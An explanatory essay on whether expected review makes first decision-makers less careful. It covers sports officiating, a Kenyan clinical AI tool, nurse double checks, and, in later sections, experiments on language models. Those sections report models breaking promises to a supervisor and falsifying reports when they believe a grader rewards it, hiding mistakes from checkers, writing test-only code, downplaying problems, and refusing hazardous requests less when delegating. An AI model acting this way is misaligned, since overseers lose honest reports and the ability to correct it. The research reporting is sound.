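After Hawk-Eye exposed a mistake, tennis officials' later calls tended to shift in the opposite direction. When it reversed an "in" call, officials called fewer close balls "in" for the rest of the match, and when it reversed an "out" call, they called more "in". By one estimate, each additional reversal of an "out" call shifted later calls 8.9 percentage points more than a reversal of an "in" call did (p = 0.032), which would be expected if officials particularly disliked having "out" calls reversed. But when the researchers compared each kind of reversal with challenges that upheld the same kind of call, the difference was no longer clear (p = 0.363). The data also don't identify individual officials, and a match can have up to ten, so a colleague of the official who made the mistake may have made the next close call.

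Baseball umpires seemed to adjust in a similar way, but only briefly. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike-zone boundary moved outwards on that edge during the same game (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but this could be chance (p = 0.145). The other edges hardly moved. By the start of the umpire's next game, Lee and colleagues could detect neither adjustment, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

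Part of the adjustment within games may be a statistical illusion. An umpire who makes mistakes at random and never adjusts will still appear to correct himself if the comparison includes the overturned call, because his calls up to and including that one must contain at least one mistake, while his later calls contain only the usual share. The illusion can be large when there are few calls to compare, and the average tennis match had only about five balls within 20 mm of the line. Both studies also compare overturned calls with upheld ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because every upheld call was correct. The comparison with the next game in baseball avoids the problem, and by that game the adjustment had disappeared.

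### When a team runs out of challenges

Baseball also allows a rough test of the safety-net effect within a single season in which the definition of the strike zone stayed the same. A team that has lost two challenges can't contest any more calls, so mistakes against it stand. If umpires relax when a challenge could catch their mistakes, they should make fewer mistakes against teams with no challenges left.

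A writer for the fan site Razzball counted 91,034 borderline pitches from 2026 and found no such pattern. Before any correction, umpires were wrong on 17.3% of pitches when the affected team had two challenges left, 17.2% when it had one and 18.1% when it had none. Challenges corrected a quarter of the mistakes against teams with two left and none of those against teams that had run out, so the final error rate depended heavily on whether review was available.

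The tally does not adjust for the pitches, the umpires or the stage of the game. Teams can run out of challenges only after losing two, so the last group probably contains more pitches from late innings, when umpires may be tired, and fatigue could hide a small increase in care. An economics study led by a University of Maryland professor found that umpires have limited attention and save it for the hard calls, according to Maryland Today's *MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*.

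Umpires who disliked public reversals might also tend to rule against a team that could no longer challenge them, which would fit the slight rise to 18.1%. *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos et al., 2026) studied this kind of motive and found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is unequal, according to the summary in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. Dave Roberts, manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, believes that fear of embarrassment makes umpires concentrate harder. His opinion is plausible, but there is stronger evidence that umpires shift their thresholds than that they take more care.

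### Differences between a court and an office

A tennis official learns of a mistake within seconds, in front of a crowd. In an office, the first decision-maker may learn of a correction weeks later or never, so a safety-net effect could be stronger there than in sport.

Officials also have little room to argue with Hawk-Eye, which is almost always right. An adjudicator whose decision is returned by a reviewer may reasonably think the reviewer has misread the rules, and may change nothing. The tennis researchers expect their results to apply best where the reviewing system is highly accurate. They also can't tell whether officials responded specifically to an algorithm or would have responded to any review as fast and public.

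The people who can request review also differ. Players see the ball, know the rules and have a strong reason to object at once, whereas someone whose benefit claim fails may not know that the decision was wrong or that they can appeal. Even in baseball, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of the calls that were wrong by one to three inches and open to challenge. Review may also lead workers who hate being corrected to leave their jobs, which would change who makes the first decisions. The researchers found no sign of this in tennis, where the pool of umpires stayed much the same, but it could happen elsewhere.

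In offices, on the other hand, one kind of error is often harder to correct than the other. An unemployment agency that wrongly refuses a claim can send the missing payments later, but if it pays a claimant by mistake, it may have to ask for money that the claimant has already spent. An adjudicator who expects review and dreads having an approval reversed might start refusing doubtful claims. Developers could give a language model the same tendency by penalising reversed approvals more heavily than reversed refusals during training. The overall error rate might hardly change in either case, so the agency would have to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately to notice the shift.

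## Evidence from clinics and hospitals

Researchers could see tennis officials change their calls because cameras recorded the ball both before and after players gained the right to challenge them. One health care study came close to this comparison. An AI model checked every clinician's notes but showed its verdicts to only about half of the clinicians, so the researchers could compare first drafts written with and without a visible reviewer.

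### A reviewer inside the medical record

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, which together treat more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's review tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. Each time the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the tool checks everything entered so far. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician decides whether to change anything, so the same person makes both the first decision and the final one.

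Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

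Penda learned that a check has to come early to be useful. It first considered running the tool only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient, and they found changing it awkward.

Clinicians have to deal with the pop-up and make any correction themselves, so a caught error makes extra work for them (the *k* of the incentive formula). A safety-net effect should therefore be weaker here than when the reviewer fixes everything.

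### First drafts with and without alerts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,579 visits at 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. (The abstract gives 39,849.) OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Penda had randomly chosen about half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the alerts. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the colours it would have shown.

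The researchers counted a visit as starting red if the first check of any part of the record was red, and as left in red if the last check of any part was red.

| Share of visits | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Started red, beginning of the study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of the study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, beginning of the study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
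| Left in red, after coaching began | 20% | 40% |

By the end, the share of visits left in red was 20 percentage points lower among clinicians who saw alerts. The share that started in red was also 10 to 15 points lower, so at least half of the final gap was already there at the first check. If red is a fair measure of mistakes, much of the tool's benefit came from changing first drafts, and a manager who counted only the corrections made after alerts would have missed that part.

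The researchers also had 108 physicians rate the finished records of a random sample of visits, without telling them about the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with alerts and 57% without. Because the physicians saw only the finished records, these rates exclude any errors that clinicians corrected in response to the tool.

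### Did the clinicians learn?

Korom and colleagues conclude that the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI draws the same conclusion from the fall in visits that started red.

The silent checks rule out a change in the season's illnesses or in the tool's instructions as the explanation, because either would have affected both groups, and the share of visits starting red fell only among clinicians who saw alerts. Red first checks became rarer even for the history, which clinicians enter before the diagnosis and treatment. Alerts earlier in the same visit therefore don't explain the whole improvement, though an alert about the history could have improved the treatment entered a few minutes later without any lasting change in the clinician.

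However, from March, Penda also had experienced colleagues coach clinicians in the alert group, and it discussed real red alerts in staff training sessions. It told each clinician in the alert group what share of their visits they left in red and how they ranked against their peers. The two groups diverged on both measures during these weeks. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

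The clinicians might therefore have learned from their coaches, or taken more care because their managers were watching. Penda ranked them on the reds they left unresolved, not the reds they started with, so they could have improved their ranking just by responding to alerts. But getting the record right the first time also avoids a pop-up mid-consultation, so even clinicians who had learned nothing new about medicine had a reason to take care.

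A fall in red first checks may also reflect better notes rather than better decisions. Penda set the tool to return red if vital signs were missing. A clinician who had always taken patients' temperatures, but only now began to record them before moving on, would get fewer reds without treating patients any differently. Some first reds were probably just unfinished notes, since among clinicians who never saw an alert, 45–50% of visits started red but only about 40% ended red.

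Clinicians with alerts also wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters at the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. Two OpenAI models that graded the records usually found a larger benefit than the physicians did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with alerts, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians who had spent weeks writing notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria may have learned to write notes that other OpenAI models grade highly.

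Another possible reason is that the physicians' ratings were noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only slightly more often than chance. Random disagreement like this makes any real difference between groups look smaller.

Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose last treatment check was red, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, however, the colour had no clear relationship to physicians' ratings.

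The most likely explanation is a mixture of learning, extra care and fuller notes, in unknown proportions. Penda could separate some of these by switching the alerts off for trained clinicians while the silent checks continued. The clinicians had learned something if their first drafts stayed better for months, but had probably been responding to the prospect of an alert if the drafts got worse within days. Someone would have to watch the consultations to tell whether clinicians examined patients better or only wrote more down.

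The study provides some evidence against a large safety-net effect. Korom and colleagues describe the tool as a safety net, yet clinicians who had it never seemed to produce worse first drafts than colleagues without it. But how clinicians behaved during eleven weeks of encouragement from managers may not predict how they will behave in the third year, after the coaches have moved on.

### The 2026 trial

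Four days after the first study ended, researchers began a trial to find out whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that 9,691 patients joined the trial between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The officers received no additional incentives to follow its advice.

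The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and to 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw percentages slightly favour care without it.

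This can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the figures were 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If three quarters of the tool group but only a quarter of the comparison group come from the first clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though it reduced failures at both clinics.

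Adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the result remains uncertain. Michigan Public describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds, and readers could easily miss that slightly more patients in the group with the tool had treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

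The clearer benefit was in the records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

None of these outcomes was a first-stage error rate, so the trial can't show whether clinicians' first drafts improved. The comparison group may also have benefited from the earlier study, because many of its clinicians probably worked at Penda then, and some may have just spent eleven weeks with the alerts. If they had learned lasting habits, the difference between the trial's two groups would be smaller than the tool's real effect.

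### Better records and unchanged outcomes

Clinicians didn't always act on good advice. The family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of these alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The physicians judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Like the recruiters who overruled an accurate AI, these clinicians seem to have trusted the tool too little more often than they trusted it too much.

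Following only part of an alert can improve a record more than it helps the patient. In one of OpenAI's examples, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The tool recommended adding the anaemia to the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and looking for its cause. The final record lists iron deficiency anaemia as a diagnosis but shows no further tests, and the patient benefits from the added diagnosis only if someone treats the anaemia.

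The tool also let clinicians copy its text into their notes, so the physicians who rated the trial's records may have been partly rating the AI's writing. Results that depended less on writing quality changed little. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't, and they were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost to run.

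Even if care did improve, patients' outcomes might not change much, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. A cold, for example, goes away even if a clinician wrongly prescribes an antibiotic for it. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without alerts, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they weren't feeling better. With alerts, the figure was 3.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

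The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. If the tool had prevented 13% of failures, matching the fall in treatment errors in the first study, it would have prevented only about 12 among the 4,693 patients in its group. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 14 failures. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

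Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that discouraged needless prescriptions might lead more patients to go to another clinic, even though their treatment was better.

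Ignoring the tool can sometimes protect patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, used in 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62%. Penda's quality team had found no harmful advice in an audit of 100 cases from the same version. If 7.8% of cases really contained harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would almost always include some, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

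### Nurses who check each other's doses

At Penda, nobody else corrects a clinician's mistake, but when two nurses check a medicine, the first can expect the second to find what she missed. Many hospitals require this double check for children or for dangerous drugs. The rules often call for an *independent* check, a form of blinded review in which each nurse works through the order, the drug and the dose without telling the other what to expect. In a *primed* check, one nurse first tells the other what to expect, for instance by saying, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine."

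*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises two studies by Johanna Westbrook, a researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, and her team. In the first, observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36, or 1%, received one, while 92.5% received a primed check. The other 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

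Where the policy required a double check, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did the check and 71 when they didn't. The count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors were minor. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. It suggests that primed checks, as nurses did them, achieved little, but few doses went unchecked and those may have been unusual.

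The observers recorded only errors in the doses that patients received. The result would therefore look the same whether the second nurse caught almost nothing or caught many mistakes by a first nurse who had become careless.

When the check was optional, nurses chose to do one for 26% of doses, and these had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37 for the rest). Nurses may be good at recognising when they need help. But they were also more likely to ask for a check when they weren't doing several tasks at once, and that alone could have reduced their errors.

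Nurses have practical reasons for turning the double-check into a formality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made checking harder. Some nurses also thought the check unnecessary for low-risk medicines. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The habit is hard to break because this reasoning is usually correct.

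### What the first nurse does when a second will follow

Westbrook's second study tested the first checker directly. In 41 simulated sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair worked both with one nurse checking alone and with two checking independently, in random order.

| Planted errors caught | One nurse | Two independent nurses |
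|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Two nurses caught more errors than one. If each had caught 66.3% and their misses had been independent, together they would have caught about 89%. But the second nurse added only about half of the expected gain, much as a second person did in the chemical plant experiment. Part of the shortfall may be due to both nurses missing the same planted errors, since some were probably hard for everyone to spot.

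Social loafing may explain the rest. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they caught 73% alone, they caught only about 58% when a colleague was going to check after them. The second check did not make up for this substantial fall in first-stage accuracy.

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone. The figure seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, because pairs caught more errors overall.

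It is unclear why this happened mainly to the less experienced nurses. They may have assumed that the colleague checking after them would know better, which would fit Conte and Jacobs's results. Or newer nurses may rely on a fixed routine that a partner disrupts. The more experienced nurses did surprisingly badly alone, so having a partner may have made them concentrate. Splitting the nurses into groups makes each result less certain, and a two-hour simulation can't show how they would behave with a familiar colleague on a night shift.

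This is still the most direct clinical evidence that expecting a second check can make the first one worse. Bertović's experiment found no such effect, but its inspectors had only heard about their partner, whereas the nurses worked with theirs.

The nurses' results also differ from Penda's, where first drafts improved. The first nurse faces few consequences for missing a drug error if her colleague finds it a minute later, but Penda's clinicians had to deal with every red alert themselves while their managers tracked the results. The incentive formula predicts a difference in this direction. The two settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest that the consequences of a caught error matter.

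### Removing the second check

Each second check in the Sydney hospital took about six minutes of a nurse's time. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring these checks routinely and let nurses decide when they need one. In support, she cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase.

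The unit's check may have been catching very little, or the first nurses may have become more careful once nobody was checking their work. Either explanation would support the unit's decision, but only the second would show that the check had been making nurses less careful. A modest increase in rare, serious errors could also have gone unnoticed among 4,417 children.

British researchers are preparing to test this more rigorously. The ISRCTN trial registry lists a 12-month feasibility study of reducing routine double checks in three National Health Service hospital trusts, intended to lead to a full randomised trial. The researchers plan to shadow nurses for four to six hours at a time. If they recorded what the first nurse prepared as well as what the patient received, the full trial could show whether nurses take more care when they check alone.

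## Whether language models work differently when others share the task

The less experienced nurses who caught fewer errors in pairs knew that a colleague would check after them. A later check can influence a language model through its prompt or its training. An operator can quickly delete a sentence that mentions the check from a prompt, but a habit learned in training may affect every answer, including those that nobody will check.

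### How a model could imitate loafing

Language models learn to write by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write about leaving work to others. If a user mentions that a colleague in accounts will check the figures anyway, the most likely continuation may be a rough set of figures. The model would then produce the kind of work a lazy person would, even though it doesn't get tired. Training could also make models act as if they were avoiding effort, for example if developers penalise long reasoning to save money.

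*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with copies of the language model Llama 3.3 in a game about shared risk. Two players each chose how far to go towards richer food and a more dangerous predator, shared the outcome, and then divided the credit or blame. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 764 human players claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. The model showed the same bias, but with a smaller gap of 0.031.

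People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias. In the model, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. So a model can reproduce a weaker form of a human bias about responsibility without the pattern of motives that goes with it in people. If models do put less effort into shared tasks, remedies that work on people, such as individual feedback, may not work on them.

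### Auditors who exist only in the prompt

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested the prompt route on three leading models. Each task asked for an ID that the model could find only by linking three facts scattered among about 500 tokens (word fragments) of computer log entries. Near the start, every prompt gave a wrong ID as a preliminary guess. They placed the tasks inside text from three public test sets of general research questions, software problems and conversations.

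They then varied what the prompt said about other models. It either mentioned none or said that one, two, three or five named AI auditors would evaluate the answer and correct any logical errors. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had already agreed unanimously on the wrong ID. No auditors were actually involved. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the five versions.

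| Model and surrounding text | No auditor | One auditor, no stated view | Two auditors who agree on the wrong ID | Five auditors who agree on the wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, research questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversations | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
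| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, research questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |

The version with one auditor is the closest to ordinary layered review, because the auditor has not yet expressed a view. In eight of the nine rows, mentioning this auditor lowered accuracy by at most 4 percentage points and never raised it. Six of those eight started at 97% or higher, so their accuracy had almost no room to rise. With only 100 tasks per test set, the experiment could have missed a real change of a few points.

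The exception is GPT-5.4 in the conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong ID in only about 7% of those runs, so in most of its failures it gave neither ID. That might be loafing, or it might be confusion about which task to do, since the prompt contained someone else's conversation as well as the log entries. Claude's accuracy was only 52% in the same setting with no auditor, which suggests that something about these conversations distracts models from the lookup.

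We can learn little about the safety-net effect from the much larger drops with two or more auditors, because these auditors had already settled on an answer when the first stage started work, and a real reviewer wouldn't have one yet. Psychologists would call this conformity. The experiment resembles asking a junior doctor for a diagnosis after mentioning that two consultants have agreed on theirs.

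Two results support this reading. Accuracy was usually higher with five auditors than with two, but it should have been lower if models put in less effort when more colleagues were checking. GPT-5.4 also seems to have done much of the work that a model avoiding effort would have skipped, such as looking up facts. On the software tasks with two auditors, a judge model scored GPT-5.4's reasoning at 3.4 out of 5 for citing the necessary facts, yet only 23% of its answers were correct.

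Shehata and Li advise against adding reviewers beyond a model's limit, which they put at two for GPT-5.4. Their results support that advice only for pipelines that announce the reviewers' conclusions in advance. They also found that swapping the order in which the prompt named two auditors could change accuracy from 37% to 61%.

### Shared responsibility along a supply chain

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested a different kind of sentence, about who is responsible for escalating problems. Six copies of a model each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Half of the cases contained a defect, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records or a missing document. Each copy filed a report and could escalate anything that looked wrong.

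Arslan varied one paragraph of the prompt. It made flagging problems either each agent's personal duty, which it could not pass on, or a duty all the agents shared. A control version used the same individual or shared wording, but about documentation. Arslan also varied whether the six steps belonged to one, three or six companies.

Before collecting the data, Arslan registered the hypothesis that shared responsibility would weaken escalation more as the number of companies grew. (Arslan calls this number chain length, though every chain had six steps.) The results didn't support the hypothesis. Across 345,600 requests to each of two models, the additional effect was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini (95% interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95% interval −4.1 to 1.5).

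This null result concerns whether the effect grows with the number of companies involved. An unplanned analysis did find an effect, which was about the same size with one company as with six. Arslan subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of justified alarms to measure how well a chain tells defective cases from clean ones. That difference was 3.8 points larger with personal responsibility than with shared responsibility for GPT-4.1 mini, and 5.9 points larger for Claude Haiku.

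For GPT-4.1 mini, however, this improvement was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings, which repeatedly said that the duty was the agent's alone. The other two produced more justified alarms but also more false ones, so they seem to have lowered the threshold for raising an alarm without making the model better at telling the cases apart. The control wording, which assigned personal responsibility for documentation, makes the result harder to interpret. It made both models about 5 points worse at telling the cases apart, perhaps because it directed attention to paperwork and away from defects.

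The prompt described colleagues with the same duty, not a reviewer who would fix mistakes, so the experiment tested diffusion of responsibility. It gives some reason to write "you are responsible for reporting this" in an agent's instructions, but an operator would have to count false alarms as well as correct reports to know whether that helped.

Stronger wording about blame can also reduce a team's output. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had teams of four AI agents cook soup together in a video game. Some teams had to point out bottlenecks, and others also had to identify who was causing them. When no agent was misbehaving, teams with the added instruction made 37.5% fewer soups.

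### An auditor that repeats what it reads

Arslan also examined the auditor, a model that read the reports afterwards and had to decide whether a defect existed and, if so, at which step it had entered. In 7,996 defect-free cases where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor never blamed an agent. In defect-free cases where an agent had raised an alarm, it wrongly blamed an agent 34.4% of the time for chains of GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% of the time for chains of Claude Haiku. The auditor had been told that there might be no defect and that reporting none could be correct.

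The auditor mostly passed on the agents' conclusions. It filtered out some false alarms but almost never found a problem that no agent had mentioned. The danger is that a manager will take one agent's mistaken accusation for the finding of an independent audit.

The defective cases show where the dependence came from. When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had named the true source of the defect, the auditor working from their reports found it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible steps. Given the original documents, the same auditor found the source in 60.3% of these cases.

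Arslan then deleted the clause giving the agent's suspected origin from each report and left the observations in place. Accuracy in these cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. In cases where an agent had named the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

This makes the review partly blinded. Deleting the clause gains 41.2 points when the agents are wrong and loses 14.7 when they are right, so it helps overall if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time (14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2)). The GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong in about 59% of cases, and the deletion helped overall. The Claude Haiku agents were wrong in about 27% of cases, close to their break-even point of about 25%, so the deletion made almost no difference. An organisation can estimate its own agents' error rate on old cases before deciding what to show its auditor.

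More capable auditors had the same weakness. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting a wrong suggestion raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deleting wrong suggestions helped even more, and deleting correct ones did no clear harm.

### Passing a task down instead of up

A model may also behave differently when another model will carry out the task. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous requests, first alone and then with a subordinate model they could delegate to. With a subordinate, three models refused less often (DeepSeek's refusal rate fell from 41% to 10%) and the other three refused slightly more often. When the subordinate also had tools, all six refused less often than they had alone.

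Ying and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to diffused responsibility, but the prompts with a subordinate also added pressure to finish the task, such as a deadline, which could have reduced refusals by itself. Fewer refusals also didn't always mean less caution, since GPT-5 delegated most of the requests only after rewriting them to remove the harmful part.

### What a checker's rewards teach

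Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, a checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker might be software tests, another model or a person. This training discourages only the mistakes that the checker can detect, and it can make other mistakes more common.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 20% contain obvious mistakes and 20% contain mistakes the checker can't detect. The checker rejects all the answers with obvious mistakes, none of those with hidden mistakes, and a quarter of the correct ones, perhaps because they express some doubt. Each round of training then scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often it passes.

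| | Before training | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 69% | 42% |
| Obvious mistakes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden mistakes | 20% | 31% | 58% |
| Answers the checker accepts | 65% | 83% | 90% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout, but the model's first-stage error rate falls from 40% to 31% and then climbs to 58%. The numbers are invented and real training is less tidy, but the example illustrates that the checker's false rejections matter as much as the mistakes it misses. If the checker had accepted every correct answer, the mix would have settled at 75% correct answers and 25% hidden mistakes.

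This process can happen without the model knowing that a checker exists. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the general rule with the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how natural selection changes a trait. In a small simulation, a trait that wasn't part of the reward became more common when it tended to occur in high-scoring answers and less common when it tended to occur in low-scoring ones. A confident tone could spread this way, but a trait that never appears in any answer can't, even if it would score well.

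Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things current models do to score well, including downplaying problems and writing code that works only for the known test cases. Downplaying problems is especially harmful in layered review, because a reviewer with little time depends on the first stage to flag the doubtful parts of a draft.

Training may also make the first model more like its checker. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge model can pass its own traits to the model it trains through its scores alone. If the trained model also picks up the judge's blind spots, the two models' errors will become more correlated. When an organisation uses the same model to train its first stage and to review it, the review will also catch less, because training has already removed the mistakes that the reviewer can catch.

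Rewarding the final result would come closest to training a safety-net effect into a model. If a reviewer repairs the first model's draft and training scores only the repaired version, a draft with a mistake that the reviewer always fixes gets the same score as a perfect one. Training then gives the first model no incentive to avoid that mistake (*k* is zero in the incentive formula). If training also penalises long answers, it may favour the careless draft. Scoring the draft before the repair would avoid this.

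### Models that respond to what the grader wants

A model that has learned a checker's preferences as fixed habits will keep those habits whoever reviews its work. Training can also produce a model that infers what its current grader rewards and acts accordingly, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

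Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency at several points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained the models on documents rather than stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

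Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed to finish a task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports a similar change on a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report. On harmless coding-style questions, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its responses to users, leaders and an invented EU law hardly changed relative to one another.

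This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about a grader. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader. For layered review, the result suggests that some models will adapt their first answers to the reviewer they expect. That could help if the reviewer can recognise accuracy and rewards it. However, the experiment varied the grader's preferences, not whether there was a grader, and it measured honesty and style but not mistakes. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

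Varied training may strengthen a model's tendency to seek reward by working out what the checker will score well. This strategy helps on every kind of task, whereas a trick that fools one checker helps only on the tasks that checker scores, so training on a thousand kinds of task seldom reinforces the trick. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward.

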